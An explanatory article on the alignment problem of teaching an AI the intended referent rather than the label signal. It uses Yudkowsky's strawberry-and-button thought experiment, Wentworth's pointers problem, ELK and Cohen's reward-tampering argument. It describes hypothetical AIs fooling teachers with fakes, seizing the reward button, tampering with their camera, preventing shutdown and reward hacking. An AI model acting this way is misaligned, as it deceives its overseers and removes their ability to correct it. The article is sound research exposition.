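# "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger": teaching an AI the thing meant and not the signal used to indicate it

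## The strawberry, the camera and the button

"Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It arises when a person teaches an AI by marking which examples are of the right kind. Each mark results from things like the person's judgement and a hand on a button, and the AI may learn to aim at whatever produces the mark instead of the thing the person meant. The title compares the mark to a pointing finger, because an onlooker should look at what the finger points to.

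Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem on the reference site Arbital. According to Alexei Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, Yudkowsky proposed the site around the summer of 2014. Its makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but they gave it up in 2017. By then it held a good deal of mathematics and a large body of writing on alignment. The team behind the forum LessWrong took over the public pages and, in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), estimated that Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words. An archive copy of his *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives 9 September 2016 as the date of the last edit. A shorter version appears in his *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), which he began in March of that year and updated in April.

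The learner in the thought experiment is a Task AGI (artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI that carries out limited tasks people set for it. Each task should be finishable with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts this with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a Sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. A Task AGI can stop to ask its user a question, and it needs no more power than the task demands. Describing one task safely may also be easier than describing everything people value. Arbital estimated that building a Task AGI instead of a Sovereign might bring the job down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

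### Two users and a pedestal

The task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of the AI's webcam, which a person could do by buying one at a supermarket and setting it down. Yudkowsky splits the job of teaching the AI between two people to keep their causal roles separate. User1 chooses objects, some of them strawberries, and puts them in front of the webcam. User2 watches from a control room and presses a button when there seems to be a strawberry on the pedestal. The press labels a training case as positive, and cases without a press count as negative. After training, the AI no longer depends on User1 and can make its own objects and put them in the room, perhaps with User2 still pressing the button to give feedback.

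What the AI should take away from the training cases is a goal concept, a rule that sorts states of the world into those that fulfil the task and those that do not. The teachers have one such rule in mind. The thing they mean by it, a real strawberry on the pedestal, is the intended referent. Between the referent and the label runs a chain of causes, which Yudkowsky writes out roughly as follows:

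strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it as a strawberry → User2 presses the button

Events nearer the farm are upstream, and events nearer the button are downstream. In ordinary training, the strawberry, User2's belief and the button press occur together or not at all, so a rule based on any one of them classifies the cases well. Yudkowsky notes that instead of the intended rule, the AI might learn "objects which come from strawberry farms", objects that make User2 think of a strawberry, or any sequence of events that ends with the button going down.

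The rival interpretations can give different answers once the AI makes its own objects. Suppose it produces a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool User2, who presses the button. Or suppose it builds a small robot that runs to the button and presses it. Neither event puts a real strawberry on the pedestal, but both are labeled as successes because the button was pressed.

| Goal concept the AI might learn | User1 sets down a farm strawberry | The AI makes a plastic strawberry that fools User2 | The AI's robot presses the button |
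|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry on the pedestal | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| An object from a strawberry farm | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Something that User2 takes for a strawberry | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Whatever gets the button pressed | fits | fits | fits |

The farm rule happens to give the right answers here, though it would reject a real strawberry that the AI had grown in a laboratory. The other two rivals fail in the way that worries Yudkowsky. Adding a supervisor does not obviously help. If a User3 watches the room and can press an override button to reject fakes, the AI can model User3 too, and then deceive or bypass them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a later journal article, describes the same problem for an agent that learns from rewards. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased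 people, and no observation can refute this. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a more capable learner will tend towards the rule about the button, because it predicts the labels best.

### Pixels, objects and labels

The AI in this scene is separated from what its teachers mean in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is that it sees through a camera, so it receives an array of pixels, and the strawberry is one of the causes of that array. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses this problem separately from the other. The teacher is trying to convey that a nearby cause of the picture is a strawberry. An AI that learns "this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry" can reach its goal by putting a photograph of one in front of its webcam.

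Yudkowsky's other stock example, an AGI that people can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink, has the same problem. If a programmer shows it a picture of a pink car and says "do this", the AGI has only the pixels to interpret. It might try to get more pink pixels, make the programmer show it more pictures, or make people photograph cars.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, described a real case in a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open subproblems. He had heard it from Chelsea Finn, who was working on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from behaviour. A robot had positioned a block so that it appeared to its cameras to be in a slot when it was far away. Christiano believed that the team then fixed this by giving the system information about the position of its joints. The anecdote is second-hand, and Christiano said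 that it did not show the full difficulty, but it does show the camera's part in the problem separately, because no one was giving labels.

The remaining problem is the button. An AI may reason correctly from pixels to the objects behind them and still learn the wrong goal, because User2's belief and the button are also part of the world. "The button goes down" is as much a goal about the environment as "a strawberry is on the pedestal", and an AI that pursued it would gain nothing by putting a photograph in front of its webcam. Joint sensors like those in Christiano's story wouldn't help either, because they would give the AI more information about where things are but none about which of those things the teacher wanted to indicate.

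Yudkowsky's pages don't completely separate the two problems. He calls the pointing problem a "more elaborated version" of the problem about sensory data, and his page on pointing still contains a paragraph about a glove in front of a webcam, under a note to himself to move it. But he did propose a separate test for the camera problem, which is to demonstrate an algorithm that models the causes of its input, can form a goal at any level of that model, and can spoof its own senses. The algorithm passes if it pursues only the version of the goal that concerns real objects, though one that passes could still send the robot to the button.

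### What a goal concept is

Commenting on another of Yudkowsky's strawberry pages, Christiano complained that people would struggle to think clearly about such problems, or even to tell which of them were real, until somebody said what a goal is, what a concept is and what the whole system looks like, "even very roughly". Yudkowsky answered that a concept is something that classifies states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances. For an agent that is content with a good enough outcome, a goal concept describes the set of worlds the agent tries to steer into. The more general version is a utility function, which gives every outcome a score instead of only a yes or no.

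The definition suits an idealised agent whose goal can be separated out and inspected. Yudkowsky conceded that a separable goal is a "more ephemeral" notion in a neural network trained by reinforcement. This limits the definition's use, since most systems now being trained are neural networks. For those systems, it is safer to read "the AI has learned the concept *button press*" as a statement about behaviour, meaning that, given the chance, the system brings about button presses instead of strawberries.

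Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differed from communicating a goal. Yudkowsky replied that communicating a goal means communicating the concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. So success requires that the AI acquire the right rule and that this rule govern what it does.

### Three neighbouring problems

Christiano also wondered whether the strawberry was just a small case of value learning, one in which the values are simple, local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, provided that "value" meant any criterion for preferring outcomes. Arbital called the wider subject value identification. Arbital's *Value identification problem* defines it as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced AI and distinguishing them from outcomes without value, and treats the complexity of what people value as a central difficulty. The strawberry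 example deliberately removes that difficulty. Nobody needs moral philosophy to decide whether there is a strawberry on a pedestal, and at this level Yudkowsky sets aside even the question of whether the AI mugs somebody to get one. An AI might pass the strawberry test without knowing what else people care about. But if teachers cannot use labels to convey "strawberry" to an AI, they can hardly expect to convey "a good life" that way.

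Edge instantiation is a different failure, which can happen even when the pointing has worked perfectly. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* describes it as an optimiser's tendency to find its best-scoring solution at a weird extreme of what is possible. When Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, Yudkowsky replied that the likely result was a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Only the number of smiles affects the score, so the optimiser makes each one as small as possible. Capping the score does not remove the tendency. An agent that earns 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise, can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that fill the cauldron again and again in case something goes wrong.

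An AI that perfectly understood "a strawberry on the pedestal" might still surround the pedestal with machines that replace the strawberry the moment anything happens to it. That would be edge instantiation, an extreme solution with a real strawberry. The plastic strawberry is a different failure, because the AI misunderstood the task itself. It took no extraordinary effort, so a rule against extreme solutions could easily let it through.

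The related idea that is hardest to tell apart from this one is the one with the most similar name, John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Wentworth imagines an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the model and u scores each way they might turn out. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them without observing them directly. Trees, cars and the happiness of strangers are all latent, since the eye receives only light. Yet people want the strangers to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. Wentworth pictures an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from photographs. In one world a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the photographs do not happen to show it, so the person ranks that world as high as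 the rest. The AI may then conclude that people object to mass graves only when they appear in the news.

Wentworth asks what in the environment, or in the AI's own model, corresponds to a latent variable in the person's head, and what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to it. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist. In a follow-up also titled *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski (2021) took Wentworth's main subject to be this mismatch between two ways of dividing up the world. Demski separated it from other problems that people had bundled with it, such as the manipulation of humans and the fact that many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. In Demski's example, a person may think of depression as one thing, while an AI with a more detailed model finds a cluster of conditions that reinforce each other and has no variable for depression.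 It is unclear how that AI should help, but it should certainly not try to convince people that depression has gone.

Strawberries cause little trouble of this sort. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognise the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree tells you something about the others. The same reasoning must apply to strawberries. We can therefore grant that the AI has a variable that exactly matches User2's idea of a strawberry. But it also has variables for what User2 believes and for the state of the button, and the training labels fit all three.

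### Knowing what someone meant

Wentworth and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments under Wentworth's post about whether that leftover difficulty belongs to the pointers problem. Ngo thought an AGI would likely understand very well what people mean by English words, and asked why this did not already solve the problem. Wentworth replied that the AI also has to do what he means. Suppose training has led an AI to maximise how often he pushes a certain button, and he promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he has in mind and still hand over a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he has pushed the button.

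Ngo accepted the example but classed it as a different problem. Wentworth had defined his problem as finding the variables in the AI's model that correspond to those in a person's, and an English sentence seemed to Ngo enough to find them. Making the AI care about those variables was a separate task, which Ngo suggested calling the "motivation problem". A person and an alien could talk about happiness until they agreed on what the word refers to, and the alien may still not care whether humans are happy. Ngo thought this difficulty was very different from that of a child who believes in ghosts.

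Wentworth kept the word "pointer". He argued that it isn't enough for matching variables to exist somewhere inside the AI. The people who train it need to know which variables those are, or have some other way to identify them, before they can construct a feedback signal that refers to them. Another commenter doubted that English would pick out the right variables, because an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that a person takes for granted. Ngo objected that, as Wentworth used the word, what counts as a sufficient pointer would depend on the learner. A precise phrase would be enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands, and a few labelled examples would be enough for one that people can condition with rewards. Wentworth replied that the examples for the second alien have to reward what people want along every relevant dimension, and that pointing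 means making sure they do.

Yudkowsky's AI is in the same position as that alien. If it already understands English, Ngo would class most of what goes wrong at the pedestal as a failure of motivation, while Wentworth would class it as a failure to point. The disagreement is partly over words. Neither assumes that an AI will aim at strawberries just because it knows User2 meant a strawberry.

A later commenter thought the discussion was out of date. A system of GPT-4's generation passes the butter when asked, the commenter wrote, although nobody can give a formula for how it refers to butter. This is good evidence for Ngo's premise that ordinary words pick out the right variables. It is weaker evidence about what a system aims at after people have trained it on labels, because when the request succeeds, the butter's arrival, the person's belief that it has arrived and any reward for passing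 it all occur together.

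## Why a better predictor may learn the button

As long as the strawberry, User2's belief and the button press all occur together, the training data give an AI no reason to prefer one of them to the others. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what happens when they come apart. It has five premises:

1. The labels come from the end of the causal chain. What the AI receives is a record of button presses, and a strawberry affects that record only by causing a press.
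2. A concept further down the chain predicts the labels at least as well as one further up, and better once User2 makes mistakes.
3. Training favours the concept that predicts the labels best.
4. A capable enough AI can model User2, the control room and the button.
5. The concept that training favours becomes the AI's goal.

If all five are true, the AI ends up trying to get the button pressed.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with an accident. User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Strawberries and strawberry farms can't explain the scarf's positive label, and neither can User2's psychology, since User2 never mistook the scarf for a strawberry. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, the AI has to take into account that a press is more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. A concept about the button covers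 everything that causes a press, including a strawberry, a good fake or a fall, while a concept about something earlier in the causal chain leaves out whatever happens later.

### What the mistakes are worth

Information theory has a standard result that makes the premise precise. Let X be whether a real strawberry is on the pedestal, Y whether User2 takes the object for a strawberry, and L whether User2 presses the button. Suppose that X affects L only through Y, so that the chain is X → Y → L. The mutual information I(X; L) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about L. For any such chain,

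I(Y; L) = I(X; L) + I(Y; L | X).

The last term is the information Y adds about the label L once X is known. It is never negative, so Y carries at least as much information about L as X does, which is the data processing inequality. The two sides are equal when Y adds nothing, as happens if User2 never makes a mistake.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much a few mistakes can matter. Of 10,000 training cases, 4,900 are real strawberries, 100 are plastic ones and 5,000 are other objects. User2 presses the button for every strawberry, real or plastic, and for nothing else. The concept "real strawberry" accounts for the 4,900 real ones but leaves 5,100 other cases, 100 of which got a press for no reason it can supply. The best it can do is to treat a press in this group as an accident that happens once in 51 cases. At that rate, it takes log2 51 bits (about 5.7) to record each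 press and log2(51/50) bits (about 0.03) to record each case without one. The total is

100 × log2 51 + 5,000 × log2(51/50) ≈ 710 bits.

The concept "looks like a strawberry to User2" leaves nothing unexplained. But it may be more complicated, and a learner that prefers simple concepts has to weigh that against the better fit. One way is to add the length of each concept's description in bits to the number of bits it leaves unexplained, and choose the concept with the lower total. The learner then chooses the concept about User2 if its description is less than 710 bits longer than the other concept's.

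| Training cases | Plastic strawberries among them | Bits that "real strawberry" leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 710 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 71,000 |

If the labels contain no mistakes, the two concepts fit equally well, and a learner that prefers simplicity will pick the simpler one. So a preference for simplicity is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's argument when mistakes are very rare. The objection weakens as the data grow, because every mistake adds bits that the simpler concept leaves unexplained, while User2 has to be described only once. With 100 times the data and the same rate of mistakes, the learner could use 71,000 bits to describe User2 and still have a shorter total description than the simpler concept would give.

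What the AI already knows also matters. Only about 90 characters of plain text fit into 710 bits, which is surely too little to specify a model of human vision and judgement from scratch. But an AI that already models people for other purposes only has to refer to the right part of that model, and picking one variable out of a million takes about 20 bits. This is the best reason to think that greater capability makes the problem worse.

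The inequality applies to the quantities themselves, though, and the AI has only estimates of them. It must infer User2's belief from what its camera shows. If it models people badly, its guesses about User2 may predict the labels worse than its guesses about strawberries do. Similarly, an AI that can't see the banana peel on the control room floor, or learn about it in some other way, can only treat the scarf as an accident.

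### Mistakes as noise

A sensible learner would allow for some bad labels, and the concept "real strawberry" already did so in the example. It treated every press for a plastic strawberry as a one-in-51 accident, and the 710 bits are the result. Whether a learner can do better depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If the 100 mistaken presses had been spread at random among the 5,100 objects that weren't strawberries, knowing what User2 believed would not have helped to predict them. But User2 pressed for all the plastic strawberries and none of the other objects, which is a pattern a learner can find.

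Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, claims that the errors people make when rating an AI's output are mostly regular and "compactly describable", so the best predictor of their ratings is a psychological concept that includes the errors. Alignment researchers call a question-answering model that has learned such a concept a human simulator, because it reports what a person would believe on seeing the same evidence. Yudkowsky's argument seems right about optical illusions, flattery and convincing fakes. It is weaker for slips of the hand, unless the AI can see what caused them.

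### The experiment that defeats itself

So far the mistakes have come from User2, but the AI can also cause them, even when it is honestly trying to find out what its teachers meant. Suppose it is unsure whether they meant strawberries or things that User2 takes for strawberries. The obvious test is to show User2 an object that fits only one of these descriptions, such as the plastic strawberry. When User2 presses the button for it, anyone who knows what the button is for can see that the AI has tricked its teacher. But the AI's data now includes a positive label for an object that is not a strawberry.

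Similarly, the AI can test whether the label depends on User2's belief or only on the button by pressing the button itself when User2 sees no strawberry. The label will be positive, which favours the hypothesis "whatever presses the button". Yudkowsky says this experiment interferes with the causal channel that was meant to carry information about the teachers' concept.

With the figures from the illustration, this could happen quickly. Under the strawberry concept, the button is pressed for one in 51 objects that aren't strawberries, while under the concept about User2, it is pressed for every fake that fools User2. Each successful fake therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the concept about User2 by 51. Even if the AI initially thought the strawberry concept was 1,000 times as likely, two successful fakes would make the concept about User2 the more likely one, by about 2.6 to 1. A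 failed fake is weaker evidence for the strawberry concept, since the AI can attribute the failure to poor workmanship.

### The magic box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne presented a formal counterpart to this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022). Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

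In the thought experiment, a magic box has a screen that correctly displays how good the world is as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent must learn which actions increase the reward. Cohen compares two models it might form. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's picture. An agent that maximised the number on the box would be improving the world, but both models fit everything that has happened so far.

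The box never makes a mistake, so it is like a User2 whom nobody has yet fooled, which was the tied case in the strawberry example. Cohen's agent can break the tie by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen doesn't present them as certain, and for most of them the interview describes a kind of agent or setting where the assumption would fail.

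| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without working out its aim as it goes |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of finding things out | Agents built specially to plan otherwise; Cohen has designed one |
| It doesn't start out thinking the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one | A chess program |
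| Experiments are cheap | Short-sighted agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in with its operator, with no influence outside |
| It can beat less capable opponents at a game that it is possible to win | Cohen offers no exception |

An agent that satisfies the assumptions about hypotheses, planning, plausibility and easy experiments will test the two models and reject the one about the box. The assumptions about control and winning make this disastrous. People who saw the agent holding paper in front of the camera would switch it off and end its reward, so it has a reason to make sure they can't. A long-term maximiser also never has a reason to stop acquiring resources. It would take more even to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million,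 while people would like to use some of the same energy to grow food.

In Cohen's chess example, a chess program has strong reason to favor the intended reading. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the proximal model, in which a computer on a planet simulates the game and could be interfered with. The proximal model would also be hard to test for a program that can only move pieces. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already has most of what such a model needs. The 20-bit figure for an AI that already models people rests on the same consideration.

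Developers might be able to make the proximal model more complicated on purpose. One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and telling it that this doesn't count. Cohen answered that the developers would need some signal for "doesn't count", perhaps another button. The proximal model would then become "what the camera sees, unless the button is down", which is a longer description but still workable. Cohen thought it might be possible to add enough such complications that the agent never considers the proximal model, and he wanted people to investigate this.

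Unlike Yudkowsky's version, the magic box doesn't need a fallible teacher, but it assumes an agent that investigates the source of its own reward and plans far ahead. That is a stronger assumption than that a classifier fits its labels.

### Learning that stops early

Yudkowsky argues that the problem would only be delayed if the AI learned about strawberries before it learned about people. At first, "real strawberry" would be the best concept available to it, and its teachers could stop there. But the concept about User2 begins to predict better only when the AI understands User2, which may be when it is highly intelligent and has behaved well for years. Arbital's *Context disaster* uses that name for cases in which an AI behaves well during development but not once it is smarter or has more freedom to act. *AGI Ruin* says more generally that some problems don't show up at safe levels of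 capability, and others return after a first patch has suppressed them.

Cohen's argument similarly implies that an agent too weak to resist being switched off would have reason to leave the camera alone, because it would expect tampering to reduce its reward in the long run. In the interview, Cohen doubted that the argument would hold for agents that are only somewhat advanced. If that is right, a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of how a strong one would behave.

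Yudkowsky's answer, however, holds only if the labels are still shaping the AI's goal when it comes to understand User2. If the developers have fixed the concept by then, the AI can learn how User2 can be fooled without its goal changing. But an AI that can no longer be corrected keeps whatever flaws its early concept of a strawberry had. Cohen would add that many useful jobs require an agent to keep learning what it should be doing. In Yudkowsky's scenario, too, User2 may keep pressing the button after training.

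### From the best predictor to the goal

The premise most open to doubt is that the AI's goal will be the concept that training favours. The best-known criticism of it is *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022). The essay is about reinforcement learning, where the label is a reward that the AI receives for what it did. Turner denies that training on reward will generally produce what he calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

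The reason is that a reward strengthens the rules the system was using when it received the reward. Turner's example is close to the strawberry scene: a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. The AI was presumably processing information about trash at the time, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the AI works out that the button causes these changes, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to seize the button for its own sake. If it cares about putting trash away, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to care about pressing it, and the trash would stay on the floor. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that such an AI would probably still want control over the button, to stop anyone from changing its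 values. So a robot might run to the button even if Turner is right, though for a different reason.

Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but thinks little follows from this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim. Also, if an AI gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, selecting for reward also selects for reaching that place. If the place is the only red thing around, it selects for reaching red things too. This is correct, but it describes a tie, where User2 makes no mistakes and the label always matches the task. When the label and the task differ, selection does distinguish between them.

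Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, take a position in between. They argue that when the reward is flawed, training favours some other motivation over the one developers intended. A coding AI that wants only to write correct programs will get less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. But developers don't train their systems to the highest possible reward, and training never strengthens ways of cheating that don't come up during it. The result also depends on what the system was like before training and on how simple each motivation is. On this view, the 710 bits are a pressure towards the concept about User2, but a system may finish training without learning that concept.

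Yudkowsky also rejects the premise as a general law. *AGI Ruin* holds that training hard on an exact measure does not by itself create an AI that pursues that measure in new circumstances, and it uses the same example of evolution. Yudkowsky's conclusion is gloomier than Turner's, because an AI that pursues neither the strawberry nor the button may pursue something that nobody chose. The premise is most likely to hold for the idealised design in which engineers train a classifier on the labels and then make "whatever this classifier accepts" the goal of a separate planner. In that design the learned concept is the goal by construction, so Turner's account of how rewards strengthen habits doesn't apply.

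In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answered Turner by setting aside the word "reward" and describing an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be trying to do. That observation has a physical source, and the agent can interfere with it. Cohen also called evolution slow and "fairly dumb". It can select only on what has actually happened, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. Cohen's reply is strong for agents that keep working out their goals as they act, but much weaker for systems that act on habits fixed in training.

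In a later follow-up, Turner withdrew part of the case. The 2022 essay assumed that an AI would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so training would have none to strengthen. But a language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their reading the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. Reward hacking alone would not refute this, since a model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test need not care about the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since found that OpenAI's o3 model sided increasingly, over a training run without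 safety training, with what it believed its grader rewarded, though the paper defines reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does.

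## Ways to direct the learner at the strawberry

If the labels favour the button, something else in the AI's training has to favour the strawberry. On the page about pointing, Yudkowsky considered three candidates, the simplest of which is caution.

### Staying close to the examples

An AI with what Yudkowsky calls conservatism plans events as similar as possible to the ones its teachers marked as positive. If User1 always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the AI buys the same brand at the same supermarket. It has no reason to make a plastic strawberry or build a robot, since neither appears in the positive cases.

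But "similar" is hard to define. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule allows only the 10,000 originals. The AI can't copy any of those perfectly, so it would report that it can't make a screwdriver. A useful rule lies somewhere in between, but Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" describes a single kind of rule.

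Conservatism also preserves any mistakes in the positive cases. If User2 once pressed the button for a plastic strawberry, a conservative AI would count plastic strawberries among the things it should stay close to. An AI that keeps to what people have already done is also of limited use for tasks that people can't do themselves.

In March 2016 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about conservatism using Yudkowsky's example of an AI that has to make a safe burrito. Its teachers can show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, labeled as negative, but they can't think of every poison. Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative AI would leave out the toxin because none of the good burritos contained any. Christiano (2016) felt "hopeless" about getting an AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases in the intended way. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a certain judging process,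 one that people can actually run, would accept given enough time. An AI with a concept of "definitely a burrito" could then earn high reward by making only those, so nobody would have to build in caution separately.

Yudkowsky thought that copying good burritos must be far easier than defining a judge that knows about every poison. He also asked what would stop the AI from seizing the channel that carries the judge's ratings, or from using a poison unknown to the people who built the judge. Christiano replied that the difficulty depends on how strong the judge has to be. If people judge only one burrito in a hundred, they can put 50 times as much effort into each judgement as the AI put into the burrito, and judging will still take half as much effort as cooking. He thought that a judge modestly stronger than the cook would probably be enough, but said the biggest open problem for his approach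 was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

In effect, Christiano accepts User2's verdict as the goal and tries to make User2 harder to fool. This is a reasonable way to handle the unknown poison, but it does much less to protect the ratings channel, because a robot that can press the button doesn't need to fool anyone.

### Asking which concept was meant

The second approach is to have the AI notice when its examples fit more than one concept, and ask which one is meant. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well that the researchers grew suspicious and found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A better learner would have noticed that it had never seen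 a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

In an existing framework called "knows what it knows" learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person for the label. If it had seen only real strawberries, it would still consider both "strawberry" and "something User2 takes for a strawberry" plausible, so it would ask about a plastic one.

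The AI can't ask by showing User2 the fake strawberry, because the fake would fool User2. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to ask in words, or to describe a hypothetical case in detail and from several viewpoints. If the description included the mould and the molten plastic, User2 could give the right answer.

In 2016 researchers had efficient algorithms of this type only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees held only if one of the hypotheses was correct. Mistaken labels are a further problem. Once User2 has slipped on the banana peel, "strawberry" no longer fits every label, so a learner that discards any hypothesis that doesn't fit will discard it. The method also requires the AI's description to be true. If people taught the AI to describe things by rating its descriptions, it may have learned to produce descriptions that people find convincing instead of accurate ones.

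### Keeping User2 out of the concept

Yudkowsky's third approach changes the learning algorithm. Suppose the algorithm builds a causal model in which the object on the pedestal, User2 and the button are separate parts. Its designers could make it search for a simple, direct relation between the object and the labels, and forbid any relation that passes through User2 or the force on the button. They would need a way to express "too complicated" or "too far downstream" in terms of the algorithm's model. Yudkowsky thought researchers could start working on this with the machine learning of the time.

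The forbidden concept still predicts the labels best, so training may lead the AI back to it indirectly. The AI might begin to use very complicated properties of the object, such as "reflects light in a pattern that a visual system of such-and-such a design would classify as a strawberry." This is formally a property of the object, but it contains a model of User2, and a convincing plastic strawberry also has it. Yudkowsky worries that a ban might hold during training and fail once the AI is more advanced.

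He suggested several safeguards. The algorithm might detect when its description of the strawberry starts to include material that belongs in its description of User2, or strong penalties might force everything it infers about User2 into one place. Designers could also wait until the AI has learned the strawberry concept well enough, then forbid the concept from becoming more complex. Or they could use a causal model too coarse for a person to be hidden inside a strawberry without visible signs. The limit on complexity would stop a learner that needs hundreds of bits to describe User2, but perhaps not one that already models people and can refer to that model in about 20 bits, so the limit would have to be combined with the ban.

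Yudkowsky also described a toy version that researchers could build. It would include a stand-in for User2 that makes regular mistakes, and a labelling button that the AI can press. Some of the mistakes and some of the ways to reach the button would appear only in the test, to imitate an AI gaining new abilities.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed the idea of upstream and downstream much further. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them. But some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera keep showing the diamond after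 it is gone.

To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. The aim is therefore to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can check its answers only in cases they understand. A reporter that does well in those cases may be a direct translator, which finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and puts it into words. Or it may be a human simulator, which looks only at the plan and the predicted footage and works out what a person would conclude. The two agree as long as people can tell what happened. When a plan uses a trick no one could spot, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

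The simulator is the counterpart of "something User2 takes for a strawberry". A single mistaken label favours the simulator in the same way, because the translator is penalised for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's page as an example of treating such errors as the main obstacle, but they are more hopeful about them. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person finds another answer clearly better, have a second AI point out how the person might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable.

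Perfect labels would only produce a tie, though, and training might still settle on the simulator. The authors therefore concentrate on breaking the tie. They propose a training method and then look for any conceivable case in which it fails. The case only has to be possible, not likely, so their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

Preferring simple reporters can break the tie in the translator's favor, but this may fail as the predictor becomes more advanced. The translator only has to locate the diamond in the predictor's state, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator grows as the predictor's representation of the world becomes less like ours, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or quantum fields, specifying which configurations count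 as a diamond might be more complex than describing a person's reasoning. In that case, a rule against concepts that are "too complicated" would exclude the right one.

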